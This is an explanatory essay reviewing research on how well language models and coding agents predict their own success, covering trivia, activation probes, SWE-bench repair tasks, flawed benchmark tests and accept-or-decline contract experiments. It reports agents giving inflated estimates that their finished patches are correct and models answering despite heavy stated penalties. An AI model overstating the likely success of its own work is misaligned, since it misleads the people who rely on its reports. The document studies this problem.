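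| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 3.4 |

On the trivia, individual people were about as far off as ChatGPT-4o. But some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors almost cancelled out. ChatGPT-4o's average absolute error of 3.4 was almost the same as the difference between its predicted and actual scores, so it guessed too high in nearly all of its 100 sessions. If a company gave thousands of tasks to one model, the errors would add up in the same way.

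The trivia questions made it fairly easy for people to be well calibrated. Each had two possible answers, so someone guessing would score 11 on average, and people scored 11.5. Someone who knew they were guessing could predict their score well. All these chatbots are also old.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes newer models, though it tests confidence on questions, not forecasts of long tasks. One human tester had an expected calibration error of 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting. One person can't represent people in general, but the small difference suggests that models aren't always much worse calibrated than humans.

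### When estimates vary too little

A model can overestimate its chances on hard tasks without being optimistic overall. Suppose its chance of success averages 60% across many tasks, and each of its estimates is only half as far from 60% as the true chance is. It will then predict 40% on tasks that it solves 20% of the time and 75% on tasks that it solves 90% of the time. It overestimates its chances on the hard tasks and underestimates them on the easy ones, even though its average estimate is correct. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people.

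Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 11 models that gave their confidence along with their answers, not beforehand. Across all the tests, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. But on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B underestimated its accuracy.

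The researchers also designed a test whose difficulty they could control. A model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the actual age. The true probability comes from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

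The effect was much weaker in models trained to reason. Overconfidence rose by 0.73 points for each point of added difficulty in the chat models, but by only 0.17 points in the reasoning models. A rise of 1 point would mean that confidence did not change with difficulty. The reasoning models were also not overconfident overall on this test, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%.

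*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) likewise found that models' confidence changed little with difficulty, and less than people's did. Barkan and colleagues note that it measured estimates made before answering, so the problem extends beyond judging finished answers.

The terminal tasks provide a rough check on how much of an agent's overestimate this effect explains. From the easier benchmark to the harder one, the models' predictions fell roughly 80% to 90% as far as their success rates did, which widened the gaps by 2 or 3 points. But the gaps were already 13 to 38 points on the easier benchmark. If GLM-5.2's gap kept shrinking at the same rate as tasks became easier, it would still be about 8 points on tasks that the model always solved. This can't happen, since no estimate can exceed 100%, but it shows that predictions varying too little between the benchmarks explains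 only a small part of the gap. The effect could be stronger between individual tasks, and two benchmarks are little data to extrapolate from.

The choice of tests may also make models look more uniformly overconfident in published results than they are in everyday use. Researchers often avoid tasks that models nearly always solve, because these do little to distinguish one model from another. On those tasks, the hard-easy effect would lead models to underestimate their chances.

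### Human habits and missing records

Models might also overestimate because they learned from text by overconfident people. They do copy some human habits, such as rounding. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. In the sketch study by Cash and colleagues, ChatGPT was most overconfident on the same words as people, with a correlation of 0.91. However, people and ChatGPT also found the same words difficult, so the hard-easy effect alone could produce much of that correlation.

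Imitation explains the trivia results less well, since the people weren't overconfident on average and ChatGPT-4o was. It could still explain them if the people who write online are more confident than those who answered the trivia, or write more about their successes than their failures. To test the imitation explanation for agents, researchers would need estimates from programmers on the same tasks.

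Another possibility is that models have no record of their own results. Most of the text a model is trained on was written before the model existed, so that text can't describe how well the model performs. The model does attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, but a basic correctness reward doesn't require it to predict how often it will succeed.

This explains why estimates would be inaccurate, but not why they would be too high. A model that relied on descriptions of older, weaker models would underestimate itself. Seeing a few results doesn't always correct an overestimate. Gemini 1.5 Flash saw the correct answers to five practice sketches, on which it had presumably done badly, and then predicted a score of 10 out of 20. It got fewer than one right on average. In a later experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models became less overconfident after seeing their successes and failures,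 but none stopped being overconfident.

No base models were tested in the studies that measured how far models' advance estimates exceed their results. These studies therefore show that tuned models are optimistic, but not that tuning made them so. A base model could be optimistic for the same reasons, since it could also copy human habits, lack a record of its results, and give estimates that vary too little.

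### What the model's activations reveal

A model may have information about its chances of success that it doesn't include in its stated estimate. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt). If a probe can predict success from the activations for the question alone, they contain information about the model's chances before it starts to answer.

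In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a simple probe. They averaged a model's activations for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, then subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a direction from "wrong" to "right", and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly.

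For Llama 3.3 70B, this probe ranked trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.83, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.58. Without retraining, the probe scored 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and stated confidence scored 0.69. A classifier given only the text of the city questions scored 0.67, so the probe wasn't just recognising topics. But on school arithmetic problems, the probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and stated confidence scored 0.60.

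Kale trained separate probes for facts, logic and mathematics on five tuned open models. Before the models answered, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of the models' stated confidence by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. The probes' ECE was lower by 0.18 on facts and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics. The ECE comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they could learn the average success rate from hundreds of answers already marked right or wrong, while the models had to estimate it without any results.

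Probes can do well on programming, which is closer to agent work. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on 444 programming problems. Before the model wrote any code, a probe on its activations predicted whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, and the probe still scored 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the effect of prompt length from the activations.

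That doesn't show the model knew its own abilities, because the wording of a problem can also reveal how hard it is. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran a similar test on problems from the same benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe scored 0.90, but a classifier given only a list of the problem's words scored 0.84. For a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-based classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). Even so, a model that used general signs of difficulty to estimate its chances would be more useful than one that gave every task the same number.

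Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes on competition mathematics problems with records of how students had done. The probes predicted how hard the problems were for students better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for students and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model. This fits the idea that models learn more about what people find hard than about their own results. Part of the difference may be noise, since the researchers estimated some success rates from only five attempts per problem. A probe trained on the model's own results still predicted its successes better than the students' results did.

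Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason more, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the activations still contained some information that the simple probe couldn't extract. None of these probe studies tested whether activations can predict the outcome of agent tasks that take dozens of steps after the first prompt.

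These results suggest that, at least for facts and logic, models have more information about which tasks they are more likely to get right than their stated estimates show. They don't show that a model has an accurate estimate of its average success rate and reports a higher one. A model could have information that one repair is riskier than another but none about whether it completes 40% or 80% of such repairs.

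These studies may include base models, but they also don't show whether a base model's forecasts would be too high. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe one of their Qwen models as a "base variant", and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list a Llama 3.1 8B without the "Instruct" label that they give the larger Llama model. The smaller Llama's stated confidence ranked trivia questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, although the probe scored 0.80.

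## Predictions made during and after the task

By the time an agent finishes a repair, it has read files, run commands and seen some of its own mistakes. This information should make its forecast for each task more accurate, but it shouldn't change the average forecast of a well-calibrated agent. Suppose such an agent will complete four of ten repairs and gives each a 40% chance at the start. If the work reveals whether each repair succeeded, the agent ends with forecasts of 100% for four repairs and 0% for six, and the average is still 40%. An agent that starts too optimistic should therefore lower its average forecast as it sees more evidence.

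### An estimate after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten model configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that human reviewers had screened for fairness. Five configurations came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and some were the same model with and without hidden reasoning. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after each call, then once more after submitting its work.

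Barkan and colleagues told the agents that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the tasks. All ten configurations were overconfident anyway. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task, but the Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

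Changes in the agents' ability to tell successes from failures varied by model. For four configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the estimate after submission had a significantly higher AUROC than the first one. The Sonnet models improved in the early steps and then fell below their starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Several of these models improved significantly again when asked to reflect on what they had submitted.

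The reasoning configurations were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and were no better at ranking tasks. GPT-5.1's ranking improved step by step with reasoning off, but not with reasoning set to medium.

When an agent submitted early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to step 70, so the average at step 60 includes many more finished repairs than the average at step 5. Part of the rise in the averages could therefore come from agents becoming confident when they finish, rather than growing more confident while the outcome is still open.

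Similarly, Cash et al. and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* both found that many models were more overconfident after answering short questions than before.

### A separate agent judges the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks need changes to about four files on average. A separate agent running the same model made the estimates, but it couldn't run code and so couldn't test a patch.

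The table shows the average estimate before the work, at three points during it, and for the finished patch.

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Estimates for finished work were too high by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Opus. The Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, all worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%.

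The paper's table contains an exception to the abstract's claim that all results show overconfidence. At the 75% mark, Opus's estimates averaged 17% for attempts that succeeded 27% of the time, so it was underconfident by 10 points on average. Its calibration error was 0.21, about twice the average gap, so it must still have been too confident about some attempts.

Kaddour and colleagues found that the agents' falling estimates were mostly uninformative about whether the work was going badly, because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. They treat Opus as a partial exception because its drops correlated weakly with the outcome. But Opus's confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points), which is the opposite of what a useful warning would show.

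The AUROC figures show that the extra information helped little. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which the paper gives for two of the models.

| Model | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

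For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the attempts slightly better than the estimate made for the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident and distracts it from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because nobody could be sure of an exact Chromium setting name without looking it up. The agent that saw the patch judged its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

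That explanation may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The intervals overlap almost completely, and all four include or touch 0.5. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, and these three results aren't independent, since the models worked on the same 100 tasks. The figures do support the claim that seeing a finished patch didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work didn't solve the problem either. It still left gaps of 29 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 54 for Gemini and 26 for Opus. Kaddour and colleagues note that when the two estimates disagreed, the more cautious one was usually correct. But because 65% to 78% of attempts failed, almost any cautious estimate would usually be correct.

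### Why estimates rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked, while the estimates for unfinished work on SWE-bench Pro fell. The studies share no models and differ in several other ways, any of which could contribute to the opposite trends.

Barkan and colleagues had the agent doing the repair also make the estimate, with its own earlier steps in its transcript. The comparison of tuned models showed that a model can be more confident in an answer just because the answer appears to be its own. Kaddour and colleagues instead used an observer that read the record of another agent's attempt.

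The prompts also encouraged different predictions. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, but also warned that a task might be impossible. Kaddour and colleagues asked the onlooker to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. An onlooker asked to look for confusion will probably find some in most long attempts, including successful ones.

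The tasks also differed in difficulty. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75% in mid-2025 and 81% by early 2026, whereas the three models on SWE-bench Pro succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. Attempts at harder tasks probably contain more errors and dead ends that an observer can see.

The timing of the estimates may matter most. Kaddour and colleagues placed their checkpoints at fractions of each attempt's full length, so the work was unfinished at every checkpoint. Once there was a finished patch to judge, the estimates rose by 26 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 10 for Gemini and 44 for Opus. The final reviewer saw the patch but not the work that led to it. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Barkan and colleagues' later averages include more and more finished repairs. In both studies, models could be more confident about finished work than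 about unfinished work.

This explanation must be incomplete, because GPT-4o's confidence fell under the same conditions in which the Sonnet models' confidence rose. To separate the causes, researchers could save an agent's attempts, show each one to a fresh copy of the same model, and ask for estimates with the same prompt at the same steps. If the copy's estimates were lower than the agent's, that would mean doing the work itself raises confidence.

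### Search results and program output

An agent's tools also affect what it learns from its work. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search, which returns text that may be irrelevant, with running code, which returns a definite result or an error. The paper tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using trivia questions for search and mathematics problems for code. The model answered without a tool, with a prompt telling it to use one, or after reinforcement learning in using one.

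Xuan and colleagues measured the model's average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong. Confidence in these wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. They conclude that search causes severe overconfidence and that running code reduces it.

Confidence in wrong answers differs from the overconfidence gap because it ignores changes in accuracy. The last column below subtracts accuracy from confidence in wrong answers, using unrounded figures. This approximates the gap if the model is about as confident when it is right. For the trained versions, the result is within about 3 points of the calibration error the paper reports separately. Each cell gives the results without the tool, with a prompt to use it, and after training.

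| Test | Accuracy | Confidence in wrong answers | Approximate gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 16%, 34%, 43% | 88%, 90%, 95% | 72, 56, 52 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 19%, 22%, 27% | 86%, 91%, 97% | 67, 69, 69 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12%, 4%, 18% | 97%, 92%, 87% | 85, 87, 69 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 16%, 6%, 20% | 97%, 90%, 88% | 81, 85, 68 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63%, 49%, 77% | 97%, 91%, 89% | 34, 43, 12 |

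By this measure, search narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 20 points on one set of trivia questions and barely changed it on the other, because search also made the model right more often. Prompting the model to use code widened the gap on all three mathematics tests, because accuracy fell more than confidence did. The gap narrowed only when the model was trained to use code. Search did make the model more confident in its wrong answers, which would matter to a user who relies on them, but the study doesn't show that search makes a model more overconfident overall.

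Xuan and colleagues' explanation is still plausible for confidence in mistakes. A program crash is evidence that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may become more confident simply because it searched. But the experiment never used search and code on the same questions. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at 97%, so it had little room to rise.

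The trained versions also provide evidence about the causes of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning was associated with higher confidence in wrong answers on trivia but lower confidence on mathematics, so its effect on confidence varies by subject. The starting model had already been tuned, as in most of the other experiments with correctness rewards.

Tool use alone left most of the error in place, but Xuan and colleagues reduced it by including stated confidence in the reward. With a full Brier penalty, right and wrong answers given with zero confidence earned the same reward, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. When every right answer earned more than every wrong one, accuracy was 46% and the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

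Running code is not enough to correct a forecast on longer work. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could run commands and Python throughout, and the Sonnet models still became more overconfident. A repair can run without errors and pass every check the agent thought of, yet fail a test the agent never saw. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run code at all, so their estimates may be worse than those of a reviewer that can. However, letting them run the benchmark's own tests would have given away the result.

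### Do models favour their own patches?

A reviewer might overrate a patch because the same model wrote it. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. The table shows the average estimates.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. A simpler explanation than favouritism is that GPT's patches were better. In the full set of 100 tasks, 35% of GPT's patches passed, against 22% of Gemini's. Gemini also gave both sets of patches higher ratings than GPT did. Averaged over the two reviewers, models gave their own patches 73% and the other model's 71%, so favouritism would account for about 2 points of the 38- and 55-point gaps.

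That figure comes from 25 tasks, so it could easily be off by several points, and Opus wasn't included. Each reviewer also received the patch as a proposal to examine, not as something it had just written. The result is therefore evidence against a preference for familiar-looking code, but an agent might still trust work more when it's in its own transcript.

### How much flawed tests could explain

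Both benchmarks grade a patch with hidden tests, which usually come from the change that originally fixed the issue. These tests can depend on details that the task never mentions. For example, one task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a patch that does the job still fails if it gives the function a different name. If the agent was 90% confident in that patch, the study counts a sound judgment as overconfidence.

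The audits of SWE-bench Verified found many such cases. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a sample chosen because a model failed can't give the rate for the whole benchmark.

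Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how much overly strict tests lower scores. Two language models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having such tests. The researchers then had a model loosen those tests and regraded failed patches from the 30 best-scoring submissions. If every patch that then passed were counted as correct, each submission's success rate would rise by 7 to 12 percentage points. These figures are upper limits, because a loosened test can also let a wrong patch through.

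Weak tests cause the opposite error. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers found overly strict new tests on 53 tasks and revised or removed them, but others may remain. The two corrections are similar in size but work in opposite directions, so there is little reason to think fairer grading would shrink the gaps in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

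Success rates on SWE-bench Verified may also be too high if models saw the official fixes during training. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies could recite parts of these fixes from memory. An agent that has seen the answer will do better on the benchmark than on a new repair, so if its estimates stay the same, it will be more overconfident in practice than on the benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro, where Kaddour and colleagues found their large gaps, has more severe problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated pipeline judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. Excluding tasks that were broken mainly because weak tests let wrong work pass, 23% to 25% had faults that could fail correct work. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the tasks using two models but didn't regrade any patches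 from this benchmark.

A third estimate comes from Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that a language model checked agents' patches for 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the official tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. If the first figure is a share of correct patches and the second a share of wrong ones, a model's true success rate is (observed rate − 0.085) / 0.675. For GPT-5.2-Codex, whose official rate is 35%, that gives about 39%.

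The table applies each estimate to the gaps for finished patches. The first two corrections deliberately favor the models. One assumes that, for every task with a fault that could fail correct work, the agent's repair was correct but marked as a failure. The other assumes that the agents failed every task with overly strict tests, and that 61% of those failed patches would pass looser tests, as Aggarwal and Hu found for the failed patches they regraded on SWE-bench Verified.

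| Correction | GPT-5.2-Codex gap | Gemini 3 Pro gap | Claude Opus 4.5 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 55 | 34 |
| Faulty tasks, from OpenAI's human review | 13 | 30 | 9 |
| Strict tests, from Aggarwal and Hu | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Datacurve's error rates | 34 | 57 | 34 |

Under the generous assumptions, flawed tests could explain about two-thirds of the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex, nearly three-quarters for Opus and under half for Gemini. Datacurve's figures suggest that flawed tests explain almost none of the gap, since the incorrect patches that pass offset most of the correct ones that fail. But if those figures are shares of all patches instead, success rates would rise by 15.5 points and the gaps would be about 22, 40 and 19 points.

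The results of the largest repair effort so far are consistent with a bigger effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. By their count, 403 of these (55% of the benchmark) had a main defect of a kind that can make correct work fail. In principle, that is enough to account for the whole gap for GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus. But for 223 of the 403, the only task-specific repair was to the grading files, often to stop a script from running far more tests than necessary. Such scripts sometimes failed good patches by running out of time or memory, but it isn't known how often this happened to the patches that Kaddour and colleagues collected. The other 180 tasks make up 25% of the benchmark, the same share as in OpenAI's human review.

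Lenient tests are also common in SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. It also found a task whose tests required a wrong result, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable.

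Newer models solve 87% to 99% of the repaired tasks, but this doesn't show how the three older models would have done. Testing that directly would mean rerunning those models on the repaired benchmark and collecting new estimates. Regrading the saved patches wouldn't be enough, because many repairs changed the instructions, and an agent with clearer instructions may write a different patch.

The reviewers may also be somewhat better at telling good patches from bad than their AUROC scores of 0.51 to 0.58 suggest, because AUROC usually moves towards 0.5 when the tests mark patches wrongly.

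Regrading the patches can't make all the estimates right, because each model's 100 attempts have only one true success rate. Opus predicted 17% at the three-quarter mark and 61% for the finished patches, and its true rate can't be close to both. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which would be accurate only if nearly every patch that failed the tests was correct.

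## How estimates affect the choice to attempt a task

An overestimate does harm only when a person or the model acts on it, and a model that overestimates its chances could still choose its tasks well if it is cautious enough. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues studied how models choose when failure carries a penalty.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The model played a software contractor. It saw a short Python task, estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned a dollar if the code passed every test or lost a dollar otherwise. If it declined, it got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded. Each run had nine contracts, and the earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation.

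The researchers drew tasks from two pools, one of tasks that every model had solved and one of tasks that none had. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, and the researchers used each order once. Half the contracts at every position were therefore for solvable tasks, and earlier results did not help predict the next one. A model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, as would one that declined everything. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract.

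Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline some contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The average estimate stayed above 50% for every model, even after repeated failures. Unlike the first experiment's prompt, this one specified that the model would get a single attempt with no written reasoning. The high estimates here are therefore less likely to result from models failing to account for that restriction.

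### Why declining more work paid

Declining contracts is profitable only if the model turns down a larger share of the unsolvable ones than of the solvable ones. If it accepts a fraction a of the solvable contracts and a fraction b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is 0.5a − 0.5b dollars. A model that decided by coin toss would accept half of each kind and earn nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 made money even though its ability to rank the contracts didn't improve. Raising the cut-off helped the imaginary Model C, which ranked its ten tasks perfectly. It can also help a model that ranks tasks less well, as the invented contracts below show.

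| Stated chance | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts | Profit from accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | $2 |
| 70% | 2 | 4 | −$2 |

A model that accepts every contract it gives more than a 50% chance of success takes all ten and earns nothing. With a cut-off of 80%, it takes only the first four and earns two dollars, or 20 cents per contract offered. Its estimates are the same in both cases, with an average of 78% and an AUROC of 0.70. They rank the contracts somewhat better than chance, but the ranking has no effect at the lower cut-off because the model accepts every contract.

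Similarly, Barkan and colleagues found that the models whose profits grew most improved only slightly at ranking and made most of their extra profit by accepting fewer contracts.

### Inferring caution from choices

To check whether the choices were rational given the estimates, the researchers grouped the contracts by the model's running profit, or wealth, w. Within each group, they found the cut-off p that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions.

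They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. A rational model whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value, or utility, that it places on wealth w, then

p u(w+1) + (1 − p) u(w−1) = u(w)

The scale of u is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose a model with no profit or loss so far has a cut-off of 0.8. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar therefore lowers u four times as much as gaining one raises it. If the cut-off is still 0.8 when the model is a dollar ahead, then 0.8 × u(2) + 0.2 × 0 = 1, so u(2) = 1.25 and the second dollar adds only 0.25 to u.

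This is strong risk aversion, since the prompt told the models to maximise profit, and a model that cared only about average profit would use a cut-off of 0.5. All the models were risk averse at every level of wealth, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, but their test is easier to pass than it appears. Among other things, it required utility to rise with wealth. The equation can be rearranged as p[u(w+1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)[u(w) − u(w−1)], so if one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too. Any cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 therefore meets this requirement.

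A model could fail the other requirement, that it keep to a cut-off. But a model that accepts 95% of contracts will match a cut-off of zero 95% of the time, whatever its estimates are. A close match is stronger evidence of keeping to a cut-off in a model like Sonnet 3.5, which came to accept only about half.

The choices also can't show whether a model is risk-averse or less confident than it states. A model that accepts a task only when its stated chance of success is at least 80% may be avoiding losses, or it may be acting as if a stated 80% were an even chance. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides decisions. They take the close match between stated confidence and choices as reassurance, but both explanations predict that match.

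### How far caution offsets optimism

Suppose a model's estimates are 30 percentage points too high on every task, and it attempts only tasks where its estimate is at least 80%. The high cut-off offsets the overestimates, because an estimate of 80% corresponds to a true chance of 50%, which is the right cut-off when the benefit of a success equals the harm of a failure.

With other stakes, the two errors may no longer cancel. If success paid three dollars and failure still cost one, a model would maximize expected profit by accepting any contract with a true chance of success above 25%. The risk-averse model would assign the three dollars a value of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125 and the loss a value of −4, so it would accept only when its stated chance was above 4 / 5.3125 ≈ 75%, which corresponds to a true chance of 45%. It would therefore turn down contracts with a true chance between 25%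 and 45%, which are profitable on average.

A high cut-off may also explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell so much further than its estimates. If many estimates are just above the cut-off, lowering them slightly puts many contracts below it.

Other work suggests that risk aversion is common in language models but not very consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found it in all twelve models they tested on an investment task, but the models' preferences were inconsistent across prompts. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO reliably gave models a chosen attitude to risk, while prompting was ineffective.

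Preference training could change which jobs an agent accepts without changing its estimates of success. It could also raise those estimates while making the agent more cautious, so that its choices stayed about the same.

### What happens when the stakes change

The caution in the contract experiment may have come partly from the prompt, which included the instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". It also included a statement that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that the model should be more judicious in future. A model that became choosier after failures may have been following this advice. To measure the effect of the failures themselves, researchers would have to run the experiment without the advice.

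The model also gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, with the estimate first. It may write "YES" after "85%" because that is the natural continuation. It could also decide to accept before writing the estimate, then give a number that fits.

The stakes never changed either, so a model that accepted tasks whenever its estimate was above 80%, regardless of the stakes, would pass the rationality test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes for ten models. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring, except that here the prompt gives the penalty instead of the threshold. The best threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

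As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which is reasonable, but they also kept answering almost every question. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
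|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

On average, the ten models would have avoided about three-quarters of their loss if they had acted on their own stated confidence. The rest came from overconfidence. Even if their decisions had matched their estimates perfectly, all ten would have done worse than if they had abstained from every question.

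The prompt may have discouraged abstaining, since the instruction to "provide your best answer" came just after the explanation that models could abstain. A second version, with instructions to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference, but it still included a request for the best answer. The choice also came later than in the contract experiment, where models decided whether to take a job before writing any code. Models may decline a job more readily than they withhold an answer they have already worked out.

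The two results are compatible. A model can have a consistent cut-off for attempting tasks at one level of stakes and still fail to adjust it when the stakes change. An agent that seems suitably cautious on low-stakes tasks may therefore be far too bold when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

Measuring confidence separately from the decision avoids the problem of getting both from a single reply. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) did this without asking models to state their confidence. In its Delegate Game, most models' decisions were related to their earlier uncertainty, as indicated by their token probabilities or by whether they had previously answered correctly.

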